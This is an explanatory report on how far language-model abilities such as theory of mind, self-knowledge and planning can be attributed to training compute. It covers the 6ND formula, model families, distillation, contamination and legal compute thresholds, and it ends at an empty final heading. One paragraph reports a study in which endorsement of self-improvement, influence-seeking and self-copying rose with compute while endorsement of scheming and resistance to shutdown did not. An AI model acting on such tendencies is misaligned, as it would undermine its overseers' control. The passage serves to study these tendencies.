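# Attributing theory of mind, self-knowledge and planning in language models to training compute

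## What is being measured, and what compute means

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Among the many models released since 2020, the newer ones mostly do better than the older ones on tests of three abilities: theory of mind (keeping track of what others believe, want and know), self-knowledge (being right about oneself) and planning. Developers also used more computation to train the newer models. The extra computation may well have produced the better scores, but a developer that builds a bigger model usually changes several other things in the same release, and a test score does not show which change raised it.

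*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews how two OpenAI models, GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), did on stories about a character with a mistaken belief. Trott and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 struggled to match human answers, while Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. The two studies used different stories. OpenAI used more computation for GPT-4, though how much more is a guess because it has not published the model's size. It also used different text and different training afterwards, and in the three years between the releases anyone could have posted the classic stories and their answers on the web. Hu and colleagues also worry that developers of commercial models may keep adding new test items to the training data, which would raise scores while computation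 stayed the same. They call this "training away".

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have under a billion parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions. Before a model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness".

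Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and predicts each next token, while an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Post-training covers all later training. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning), and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the algorithm makes the better-rated ones more likely. Some post-training produces models called reasoning models, which write out their working before answering.

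Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more.

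The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through several examples without naming the models. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the same formula gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second model has about one-sixth as many parameters but took nearly twice the compute, so size and compute are different quantities, although people often use one as a stand-in for the other.

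The formula has limits, most of which matter here. It suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are used for each token, so N has to be that smaller number. The formula also ignores the extra compute needed to relate tokens to one another across very long texts. Finally, it counts every token equally, regardless of the quality of the text or whether the model has already trained on it. One developer on the Commission's list trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the formula counts as ten trillion tokens.

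If D covers only the pretraining text, the estimate omits post-training compute. Adding it is awkward because much of the compute for reinforcement learning and machine-written training data goes into generating text, a good part of which the developer discards. The European Commission wants developers of the largest models to count the discarded text too, so a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100. It does not ask them to count the compute that went into a parent model used for distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs. A distilled model can therefore depend heavily on compute that its own total excludes.

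A second way to estimate C is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission does this for a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours, assumes the chips ran at half their peak speed, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the 6ND formula, that much compute implies more than 100 trillion training tokens, about three times the largest figure for any other model on the list. Perhaps the chips ran well below half their peak speed, or some of the hours went on work other than training that model. Either way, published compute figures can be off by much more than the 30% the guidelines allow, and any study that plots scores against those figures will contain the same error.

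Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to produce a token, so a model with 3.8 billion parameters that replies in 20 tokens uses about 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 500 times as much, but its training compute, C, stays the same.

### Three abilities, with a test item for each

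The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In Hu and colleagues' version, based on a 1985 experiment with children, Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it under the couch. The test-taker must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the table. Someone who kept track of the sandwich but not of Sally's belief would answer "under the couch", so the task distinguishes knowing where an object is from knowing where someone thinks it is.

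Hu and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model's answers match people's from the claim that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with multiplication, where a lookup table gives the correct product of two numbers without multiplying. Researchers conflate the two claims when they write that a model "has" theory of mind. Comparisons between model sizes nearly always measure the answers, so in those comparisons "theory of mind" is best read as a name for test performance.

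Self-knowledge is a model's accuracy about what it knows, what it is and what situation it is in. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the first of these by having models propose an answer to a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. A user's question to a text-only chatbot, such as "Can you hear the music in my room?", can test whether the model knows its situation. The right answer is no, but "yes" would be an ordinary reply in the human conversations that fill a pretraining corpus, so the model has to draw on facts about itself that most of its training text does not contain. Self-knowledge also includes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

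The neatest tests of planning use sentences in which an early word depends on a later one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", where "an" is correct only because of the word that follows. "A" is more common in English, so a model that has not planned beyond the next token will tend to produce "a". Hanna and Ameisen say a model is doing latent planning when, without writing out a plan, it has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that fit. Producing "an" is only behavioral evidence of this, so they tested for the cause by altering the internal representations and observing the effect on the output.

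### Two comparisons and one causal question

A model family is a set of models in several sizes that one developer releases together under one name and version. A within-family sweep gives the same test to several sizes of one family. Hanna and Ameisen ran one on five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had to choose between "a" and "an", the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an" where the sentence called for it.

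A cross-family comparison gives the same test to models from different families or developers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compares several families by training compute. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their scores rose only at about 10²³ FLOP. (Wei and colleagues call an ability that appears this way "emergent"; whether the suddenness is real is disputed.) Between those two amounts of compute, GPT-3 models could do some arithmetic and LaMDA models could do almost none. Compute evidently mattered in both families, but something else also affected how much was needed.

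Both designs are attempts on a single causal question: how much would the score change if only compute changed? To put it exactly, let S(c, r) be the score a model would get if its developer trained it with compute c and recipe r, where the recipe is everything else: the choice of text, the architecture, the post-training. The effect of going from compute c₁ to c₂ is

S(c₂, r) − S(c₁, r)

with the same r in both terms. Comparing an old model with a new one gives something else, namely S(c₂, r₂) − S(c₁, r₁), in which the recipe has changed as well. Anything in the recipe that varies along with compute and also moves the score is a confounder: its effect passes for an effect of compute.

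An invented example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose the old model scores 20 and the new one 75. A model trained on the new recipe with the old amount of compute scores 50, so 30 of the 55 points between old and new came from the recipe and 25 from compute. But a model trained on the old recipe with the new amount of compute scores only 30, so the same extra compute added 10 points there. Both figures are correct, because the effect of compute can depend on what a developer does with it, and a single number for "the contribution of compute" may not exist. At the frontier, the two missing models would also each cost about as much to train as the real ones, and outsiders are unlikely to see them.

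Even "only compute changed" is ambiguous, because compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A developer can use ten times the compute by having ten times the parameters, ten times the text, or a smaller increase in both, and there is no reason to expect the same gain from each. Wei and colleagues note that many model families use the same amount of training text for every size, so compute rises roughly in step with parameters. Comparing models within such a family can at best measure the effect of compute added through size. They also mention an exception, Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute. By the formula, this means it was trained on about four times the text.

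The answer matters outside research because several laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. In the European Union, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, in the text as consolidated in July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that Illinois adopted the same figure in July 2026. All of these thresholds rest on the assumption that compute tracks the abilities that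 worry legislators. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but defends it as a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. If better data and post-training account for much of the improvement, a model can have these abilities and stay below the threshold. The Commission may still designate such a model on other grounds. California's definition of a frontier model has no similar provision, though the legislature conceded in its findings that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

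## What stays fixed within a model family, and what does not

Two models from the same family are the closest that researchers can download to a pair trained with the same recipe but different compute. How close they are depends on what the developer held constant. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) strictly defines a scaled family as models that share an architecture and a distribution of training text, and differ only in their numbers of parameters and training tokens. Many of the families that companies release under one name do not meet this definition.

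### Pythia, a family built as an experiment

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), mainly at the research group EleutherAI, set out to meet these conditions in *Pythia*. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Every model processed the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. They saved 154 copies of each model, known as checkpoints, during training so that anyone can trace how a score developed. They also applied some design choices to every size despite expecting them to hurt the small models, because they cared more about consistency than about good scores.

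Some training settings still change with model size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, peaks about eight times higher for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest. Large networks tend to become unstable at rates that suit small ones, so a single rate would have put either the smallest or the largest models at a disadvantage. "The same recipe" therefore has to mean the same rule for choosing settings, and developers can disagree about the rule.

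Small inconsistencies in training settings may matter a good deal. In the first version of Pythia, the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the others, and three model sizes used batches of text twice as large as the rest. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite to fix this, expecting no significant effect on their findings, and reran their analyses to check. Yet Choshen and colleagues report a 40% difference in loss (the error in predicting the next token) between the two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In another experiment they cite, thirty times more training text changed the loss by 50%. A 40% change from correcting a few settings is surprising, and confirmation would be useful.

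Because Pythia's training text and its order are public, researchers can also run the reverse experiment, keeping compute the same and changing the text. Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining 7% of the text, and trained to the end again. On a test of which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, the retrained models chose the stereotyped answer less often at all four sizes tried. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring the opposite. Different developers' corpora differ in far more than pronouns, so their models may behave differently even when trained with the same compute.

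### Families built for use

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is as open as Pythia but much less uniform. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes, and the researchers released the training text, code and logs for all of them. The amount of training text rises with model size, from 4.05 trillion to 6.6 trillion tokens. The middle model has the highest peak learning rate, and the largest has a different attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another). The smallest finished model is an average of three copies, and the other two are each an average of four.

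Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models but not the text they were trained on. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the smallest model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models on about 7 trillion. Alibaba's team built the larger dataset by relaxing a quality filter and found that it brought no significant improvement. The smallest Qwen2 model therefore differs from the other dense models in both the amount and the quality of its training text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a dataset of 18 trillion tokens, but its list of the seven open models does not include token counts. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training text, compiles training tokens and compute for three sizes each of Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.

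| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | What is public | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | Token counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 0.3T each | Weights, text, order, checkpoints | 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²² | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05T, 5.6T, 6.6T | Weights, text, code, checkpoints | 1.7 × 10²³, 4.4 × 10²³, 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Walsh and colleagues |
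| Qwen2 (dense) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 72B | 12T, then about 7T each | Weights | 3.6 × 10²², 6.3 × 10²², 2.9 × 10²³, 3.0 × 10²⁴ | *Qwen2 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B, seven sizes | Up to 18T | Weights | At most 5.4 × 10²² to 7.8 × 10²⁴ | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3 (part) | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 36T each | Weights | 3.7 × 10²³, 8.6 × 10²³, 1.7 × 10²⁴ | *ÜberWeb* |
| Llama 3 (part) | 1B, 3B, 8B | 9T, 9T, 15T | Weights | 5.4 × 10²², 1.6 × 10²³, 7.2 × 10²³ | *ÜberWeb* |

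M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

### Why size cannot stand in for compute

The 6ND formula gives the following for the two ends of Pythia and for the smallest Qwen2.5 model:

- Pythia-70M: 6 × (7 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Pythia-12B: 6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP
- Qwen2.5-0.5B: 6 × (5 × 10⁸) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.4 × 10²² FLOP

The Qwen model has one twenty-fourth of Pythia-12B's parameters but took two and a half times as much compute to train. The 18 trillion tokens are an upper limit, but the Qwen model still took more compute as long as Alibaba used more than 7.2 trillion. Its predecessor Qwen2-0.5B, whose token count Alibaba does give, took 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is also more than Pythia-12B took. A chart with parameters on the horizontal axis would place both Qwen models far to the left of Pythia-12B, even though they took more compute.

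A model's parameter count also depends on whether it includes the embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The counts in the Pythia models' names include them. Without them, the 70-million-parameter model has 19 million parameters and the 12-billion one has 11.3 billion, so the family spans a factor of 600 in size instead of 170. If a score rises by 30 points from the smallest model to the largest, that is 13 points per tenfold increase in size with embeddings counted and 11 without. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for most analyses.

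Pythia is one of the families in which compute grows only through size. A common formula for the loss, which Choshen and colleagues fit to many families, shows what this costs. In simplified notation it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is parameters, D is tokens, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. If D never changes, the last term is the same for every model and merges with E. A sweep over sizes can then estimate A and α, but it carries no information about B and β, which describe the benefit of more text.

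The same holds for test scores. Suppose a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by c points for each tenfold increase in text. Ten times the compute then adds b points if it all goes into parameters, c points if it all goes into text, and (b + c)/2 if both grow by the same factor. With b = 10 and c = 4, these are 10, 4 and 7 points. A Pythia-style sweep would give 10, which could easily be reported as the effect of compute in general.

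Varying the amount of text within a family does not solve the problem by itself. In LaMDA, a Google family, arithmetic scores rose only at about 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues list 132 billion training tokens for the 29-billion-parameter model, 292 billion for the next size and 674 billion for the largest. Google more than doubled the text at the step where the scores began to rise. From the 29-billion model to the largest, compute grew 24-fold, about half of it (on a logarithmic scale) through size and half through text, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of size from that of text.

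### What checkpoints add

Checkpoints of a single model differ in the amount of training text but not in size, a comparison that a sweep over finished models lacks. Pythia-12B had used as much compute after 173 billion tokens as Pythia-6.9B used in its whole training, so comparing that checkpoint with the finished 6.9B model varies size while holding compute equal.

The learning rate biases this comparison against the larger model. Like most developers, Biderman and colleagues lowered the rate gradually over the planned length of training. While the rate is high, each step overshoots a little, and part of the improvement in loss comes only as the rate falls. At 173 billion tokens, the rate for Pythia-12B was still about 45% of its peak, whereas the smaller model had finished training at 10%. A developer who had planned to stop at 173 billion tokens would have lowered the rate by then.

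After 93,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-12B had used about 13% more compute than the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its published scores at that checkpoint were 68.4% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 68.6% on a set of easy science questions. The smaller model scored 67.3% on both. At this scale, similar compute gave similar scores on these tests, though the larger model may have a small advantage that the difference in compute partly obscures.

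Choshen and colleagues agree that a partly trained model generally differs from one trained fully on less text, and note that no current theory predicts how. They still found that adding checkpoints to a fit greatly improved its forecasts of the final loss, as long as they left out roughly the first tenth of training. Checkpoints are therefore better suited to forecasting a run than to comparing models at equal compute. Comparison is harder still with OLMo 2, because the last 5 to 10% of its training compute went to a different mixture of text, with more selected web pages and machine-written mathematics, while the learning rate fell to zero. Checkpoints from before that stage were trained without the new mixture or the low learning rate.

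Checkpoints also show that training on more text can make a small model worse. Between step 93,000 and the end of training, Pythia-70M's score on LAMBADA fell from 21.4% to 18.5%, and Pythia-160M's fell from 36.8% to 32.8%. Pythia-12B's score rose from 68.4% to 70.5% over the same steps. On this test, c in the formula above was negative for the smallest models, so even its sign depends on model size.

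### Small models that learn from large ones

A distilled model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, so the model scores higher than that total would predict. This usually makes the effect of compute look too small. In an invented family, models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, score 40, 55 and 70. From the smallest to the largest, scores rise by 16 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the developer distills the two smaller models from the largest, and this adds ten points to the smallest and five to the middle one, the scores become 50, 60 and 70. The rise per tenfold increase falls to 11 points, although compute has the same effect on models trained without a teacher. If the test has a passing mark, distillation can also let a model trained with less compute pass, so the ability seems to need less compute than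 it does.

The bias can also go the other way over part of the range. If the 1-billion model is too small to learn much from its teacher while the 8-billion model gains ten points, scores rise more steeply between them. A researcher who knows that a family contains distilled models can therefore only guess the direction of the error.

Pruning, in which a developer removes parameters from a trained model and then trains the remainder further, has a similar effect. If a developer cuts an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens down to 1 billion parameters and trains it on 9 trillion more, counting only the second stage gives 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is 7% of the total compute used to produce the small model. Alibaba did the opposite when it built a Qwen2 mixture-of-experts model with 57 billion parameters from the finished 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on another 4.5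 trillion tokens. The larger model's compute should include the compute already used to train the smaller one.

All the Qwen2.5 models were trained with a milder form of distillation. Alibaba's team used 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models to write some of the pretraining text, especially in mathematics, code and general knowledge. By 6ND, pretraining the general-purpose 72-billion model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 56 times as much as pretraining Qwen2.5-0.5B. All seven sizes may well have received the same text, but the smallest probably had more to gain from a much stronger teacher than the largest had from a teacher its own size. That would also flatten the slope, by an amount that nobody outside Alibaba can calculate.

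Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total does not fix a sweep that includes distilled models. Every student would then count as using more compute than its teacher, and the whole family would cluster at the high-compute end of the chart. The only clean solution is to leave distilled models out. Anyone planning a sweep over the small Llama 3.2, Qwen3 or Google Gemma models therefore first has to find out how the developer trained each size.

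Post-training raises the same worry on a smaller scale. Walsh and colleagues list the instruction and preference data for OLMo 2 separately for each size, so the chat versions of the three models may differ in more than their pretraining. Testing base models, which have had no post-training, avoids this problem but rules out some tests, since a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

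### Few sizes, one run each

OLMo 2 has only three sizes, so fitting a straight line to their scores leaves one degree of freedom for estimating how far the scores scatter around it. The usual 95% confidence interval for the slope therefore extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.4 for the eight sizes of Pythia. Even when the three scores appear to show a rising trend, they are compatible with a very wide range of slopes.

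Each size is also usually trained only once. If a developer trained the same model again with different random starting values, its score would change somewhat. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two sizes has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a four-point gap between neighboring sizes could easily be chance. Published error bars normally leave out this variation because they cover only the choice of test questions. Biderman and colleagues considered repeated runs for Pythia but decided against them, estimating that 25 runs per size would cost about 10 million dollars.

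Pythia's results on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the model has to decide what a pronoun refers to, are too erratic to support any conclusion about size. The 410-million-parameter model scored 56.7%, the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters all scored 36.5%, and the largest scored 54.8%. Five of the eight sizes scored exactly 36.5%, probably because they chose the same option on every question. Someone who had tested only the 410-million and 6.9-billion models would have concluded that the ability declines with compute. In the second copy of Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, the largest model scored 39.4%.

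van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured the variation between runs directly, for small models. They took five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and trained each nine more times, so that there were ten runs per size and fifty in all. A different random seed for each run changed both the starting parameters and the way the text fell into batches. On tests where the models did better than chance, the larger sizes scored consistently higher, and the runs of one size mostly agreed closely. That supports using single runs to rank sizes on easy tests.

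Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, were exceptions. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Two bad runs out of ten is a high rate, and they occurred at the largest size, where most sweeps would have only one run. A sweep that included one of them would have underestimated the improvement at that size.

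Two runs of the same size could also have nearly the same accuracy while getting quite different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs question by question using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. Kappa settled at about 0.5. Tests of theory of mind often use only a few dozen stories, so the choice of stories could favor one run over another. Van der Wal and colleagues did not test theory of mind, self-knowledge or planning, so it is unknown how much those scores vary between runs. The variation may be greater if only some runs acquire an ability at all.

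The cleanest families also used little training compute by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 14 times the compute of Pythia-12B. The largest OLMo 2 model reached about an eighth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and even Qwen2.5-72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, would fall short of it. Extrapolating a slope from Pythia to that threshold assumes that the slope stays the same over a further 460-fold increase in compute.

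### Matching compute by design

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, addressed the link between model size and compute by training their own models. At each of a series of compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, they trained models that divided the compute differently between parameters and text. They trained 85 models on each of three collections of text, for a total of 255. One collection contained only public-domain and openly licensed material, another filtered web pages, and the third a mix of web pages and machine-written paraphrases. Every run completed its learning-rate schedule, and fixed formulas set the other training settings from the model's width and compute budget. They then selected the best division between size and text at each budget and compared the resulting models as compute rose.

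Their interest was in gaps between test sets. They assume that the error on each set falls as a power of compute F, so that the ratio of the errors on two sets is

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

where γ reflects the gap at the start and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. When Δβ is negative, the gap closes. With Δβ = −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 0.89, so an error that is 29% higher at 10¹⁸ FLOP is only about 2% higher at 10²⁰.

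On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the gaps narrowed as compute increased. With the openly licensed text, the humanities started 29% behind science and engineering and ended within 5%. With the filtered web pages, they started 21% behind and ended 12% behind. The choice of text still made a clear difference at the same compute.

Results were less uniform across varieties of English. As compute grew, the models' predictions of Canadian text caught up slightly with their predictions of American text, those of Singaporean text kept pace, and those of Nigerian and Sri Lankan text fell further behind. Across ten varieties, the rate of catching up correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country. A single slope for English would average over these differences, and a single slope for a theory-of-mind benchmark that mixes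 several kinds of question could do the same.

Held and colleagues then increased model size and the amount of training text separately. With the amount of text fixed, larger models changed the gaps between varieties much as in the main experiment. With model size fixed at 40 million parameters, more text improved performance on all varieties and left the gaps almost unchanged. This is direct evidence that the two ways of using compute can have different effects, but it comes from very small models. The paper also gives the fixed amount of text as 10 billion tokens in one place and about 500 million in another.

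They also looked at behaviors that worry safety researchers, using sets of questions from a collection of 154 that Anthropic had generated with a language model. They sorted the sets they used into five groups and measured how much probability a model gave to the risky answer. The probability rose with compute on all three collections of text for answers expressing a wish to self-improve, to gain influence or to self-copy, which made up three of the groups. It did not rise appreciably for scheming (such as seeming helpful while pursuing other goals) or incorrigibility (resistance to shutdown, oversight or changed goals). The change per tenfold increase in compute ranged from −0.06 to +0.02 percentage points for scheming and from −0.39 to −0.03 for incorrigibility.

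Held and colleagues conclude that scale by itself increases only some risks. That is a fair reading of the data for models of this size, and the results are unlikely to be an artifact of one corpus because they agree across three quite different collections of text. But the models had no post-training, and the probability that a model endorses a written statement is weak evidence of what it would do. The largest training budget, 10²⁰ FLOP, is also slightly less than the 6ND estimate for Pythia-70M and 100,000 times below the European threshold, so a tendency that appears only in more capable models would not show up in this experiment.

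## Why equal compute gives unequal ability across developers

EleutherAI's Pythia-12B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-1.8B were trained with about the same compute, 2.2 × 10²² and 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, every Pythia model scores about as well as random guessing, while the Qwen1.5 family does better at the same compute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) made this comparison in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, then removed the difference with a small amount of extra training.

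A gap like this is a family effect, the part of a score that models in a family share and that their compute does not explain. Held and colleagues could avoid family effects because they trained all their own models. Anyone who compares finished models from several developers has to work out where these effects come from, and there are five main possible sources.

### Five confounders

Higher-quality training text can raise a score without adding to C. Developers who can afford large training runs can usually also afford better filtering and more machine-written text, so models trained with more compute tend to have better data too. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that some datasets are considered high-quality because they contain more material that resembles the benchmarks. DCLM-Baseline, the winning dataset in one competition, was produced with a filter that used a popular post-training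 dataset as its model of good text.

Release date matters because developers learn from one another, so later models benefit from more published work on architectures and training settings. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models, the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Two frontier models released two years apart therefore differ by a factor of about 25 in compute as well as by two years of shared know-how. A chart of scores against compute cannot separate these effects, so it can make compute look more useful than it is. If recent small models combine little compute with modern methods, they can bias the chart the other way by raising scores at the low end.

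Post-training can change a model's behavior a great deal with little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though this estimate is rough and varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

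Contamination means that test items, often with their answers, are in the training text, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. It can look like an effect of compute because larger training corpora cover more of the web, and because newer models train on text collected after more of the tests came out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two studies, by Roberts and colleagues and by Li and Flanigan, in which models often did better on test sets that were already public when the models were trained. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, since most developers keep their training text private. The usual remedy is to write new items. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software vulnerabilities might have affected the hacking test results of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so it built another test from vulnerabilities dating from June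 to August 2026.

Writing new test items does not prevent gains from training on the test task, where a developer includes data that resembles a benchmark's task but contains none of its questions. A model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions will be better at answering another, even on a new subject. Alibaba put instruction data into Qwen's pretraining text, and Stability AI rewrote part of the text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta trained on the test task less directly, by choosing the text mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard any of this as cheating, and most customers want a chatbot that answers questions well. But training on the test task can raise a score by many points while adding almost nothing to training compute (C).

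### Giving every model the same preparation

Since no one outside the companies can remove this kind of data from a finished model, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues added it to all of them. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and known token counts, and split them at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. They tested the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps, and fitted

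A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy and r is the accuracy of guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing when log C reaches c, and α is the slope from there on. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the accuracy gap between newer and older models at equal compute. The gap was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. For a model with 7 billion parameters, three passes over the multiple-choice questions take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/22,000 of the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B. The older models, many of which had scored at chance level, improved greatly, and the newer ones only a little. On both tests the remaining gap between older and newer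 models was close to zero and not statistically significant. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, which had looked very different, now followed much the same trend.

In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of all but the smallest on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The difference was about as large as the one they had found between older and newer models, and it disappeared after further fine-tuning of both groups. Training on the test task is therefore enough to explain the original gap, though it may not be the actual cause.

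Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing only the form of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models did no better than older ones at equal compute. When the prompt instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models did much better. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so contamination is unlikely to be the main cause. The newer models also lost their lead on MMLU when the prompt didn't list the options, which suggests that they had become better at multiple choice and did not know more.

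The adjustment also changed rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. The best score for a given amount of compute has improved since November 2023, but after the adjustment that improvement, measured as an area on the chart, was about a sixth as large.

Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples also lowered the compute at which the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing, from about 10²² FLOP (roughly the compute of Pythia-6.9B) to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP (roughly that of Pythia-410M). A straight line through accuracy and log compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after it. The point at which an ability seems to emerge can therefore shift 17-fold without any change in pretraining compute or scoring. A threshold measured in one model family is a poor guide to another unless both have had similar training on the task.

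Equal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that the models were equal before it. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics, so it could have let the older models catch up even if the newer ones had learned more of the subject in pretraining. The result for MMLU is more convincing because changing the format alone also closed the gap.

The method would be harder to apply to theory of mind. A researcher could easily generate thousands of false-belief stories, but a model fine-tuned on them might learn their pattern ("choose the place where the object was first") without tracking anyone's belief. Every model family might then score 95%, and the researcher could learn less about their theory of mind from those scores than from the scores before fine-tuning.

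### Estimates from 809 models

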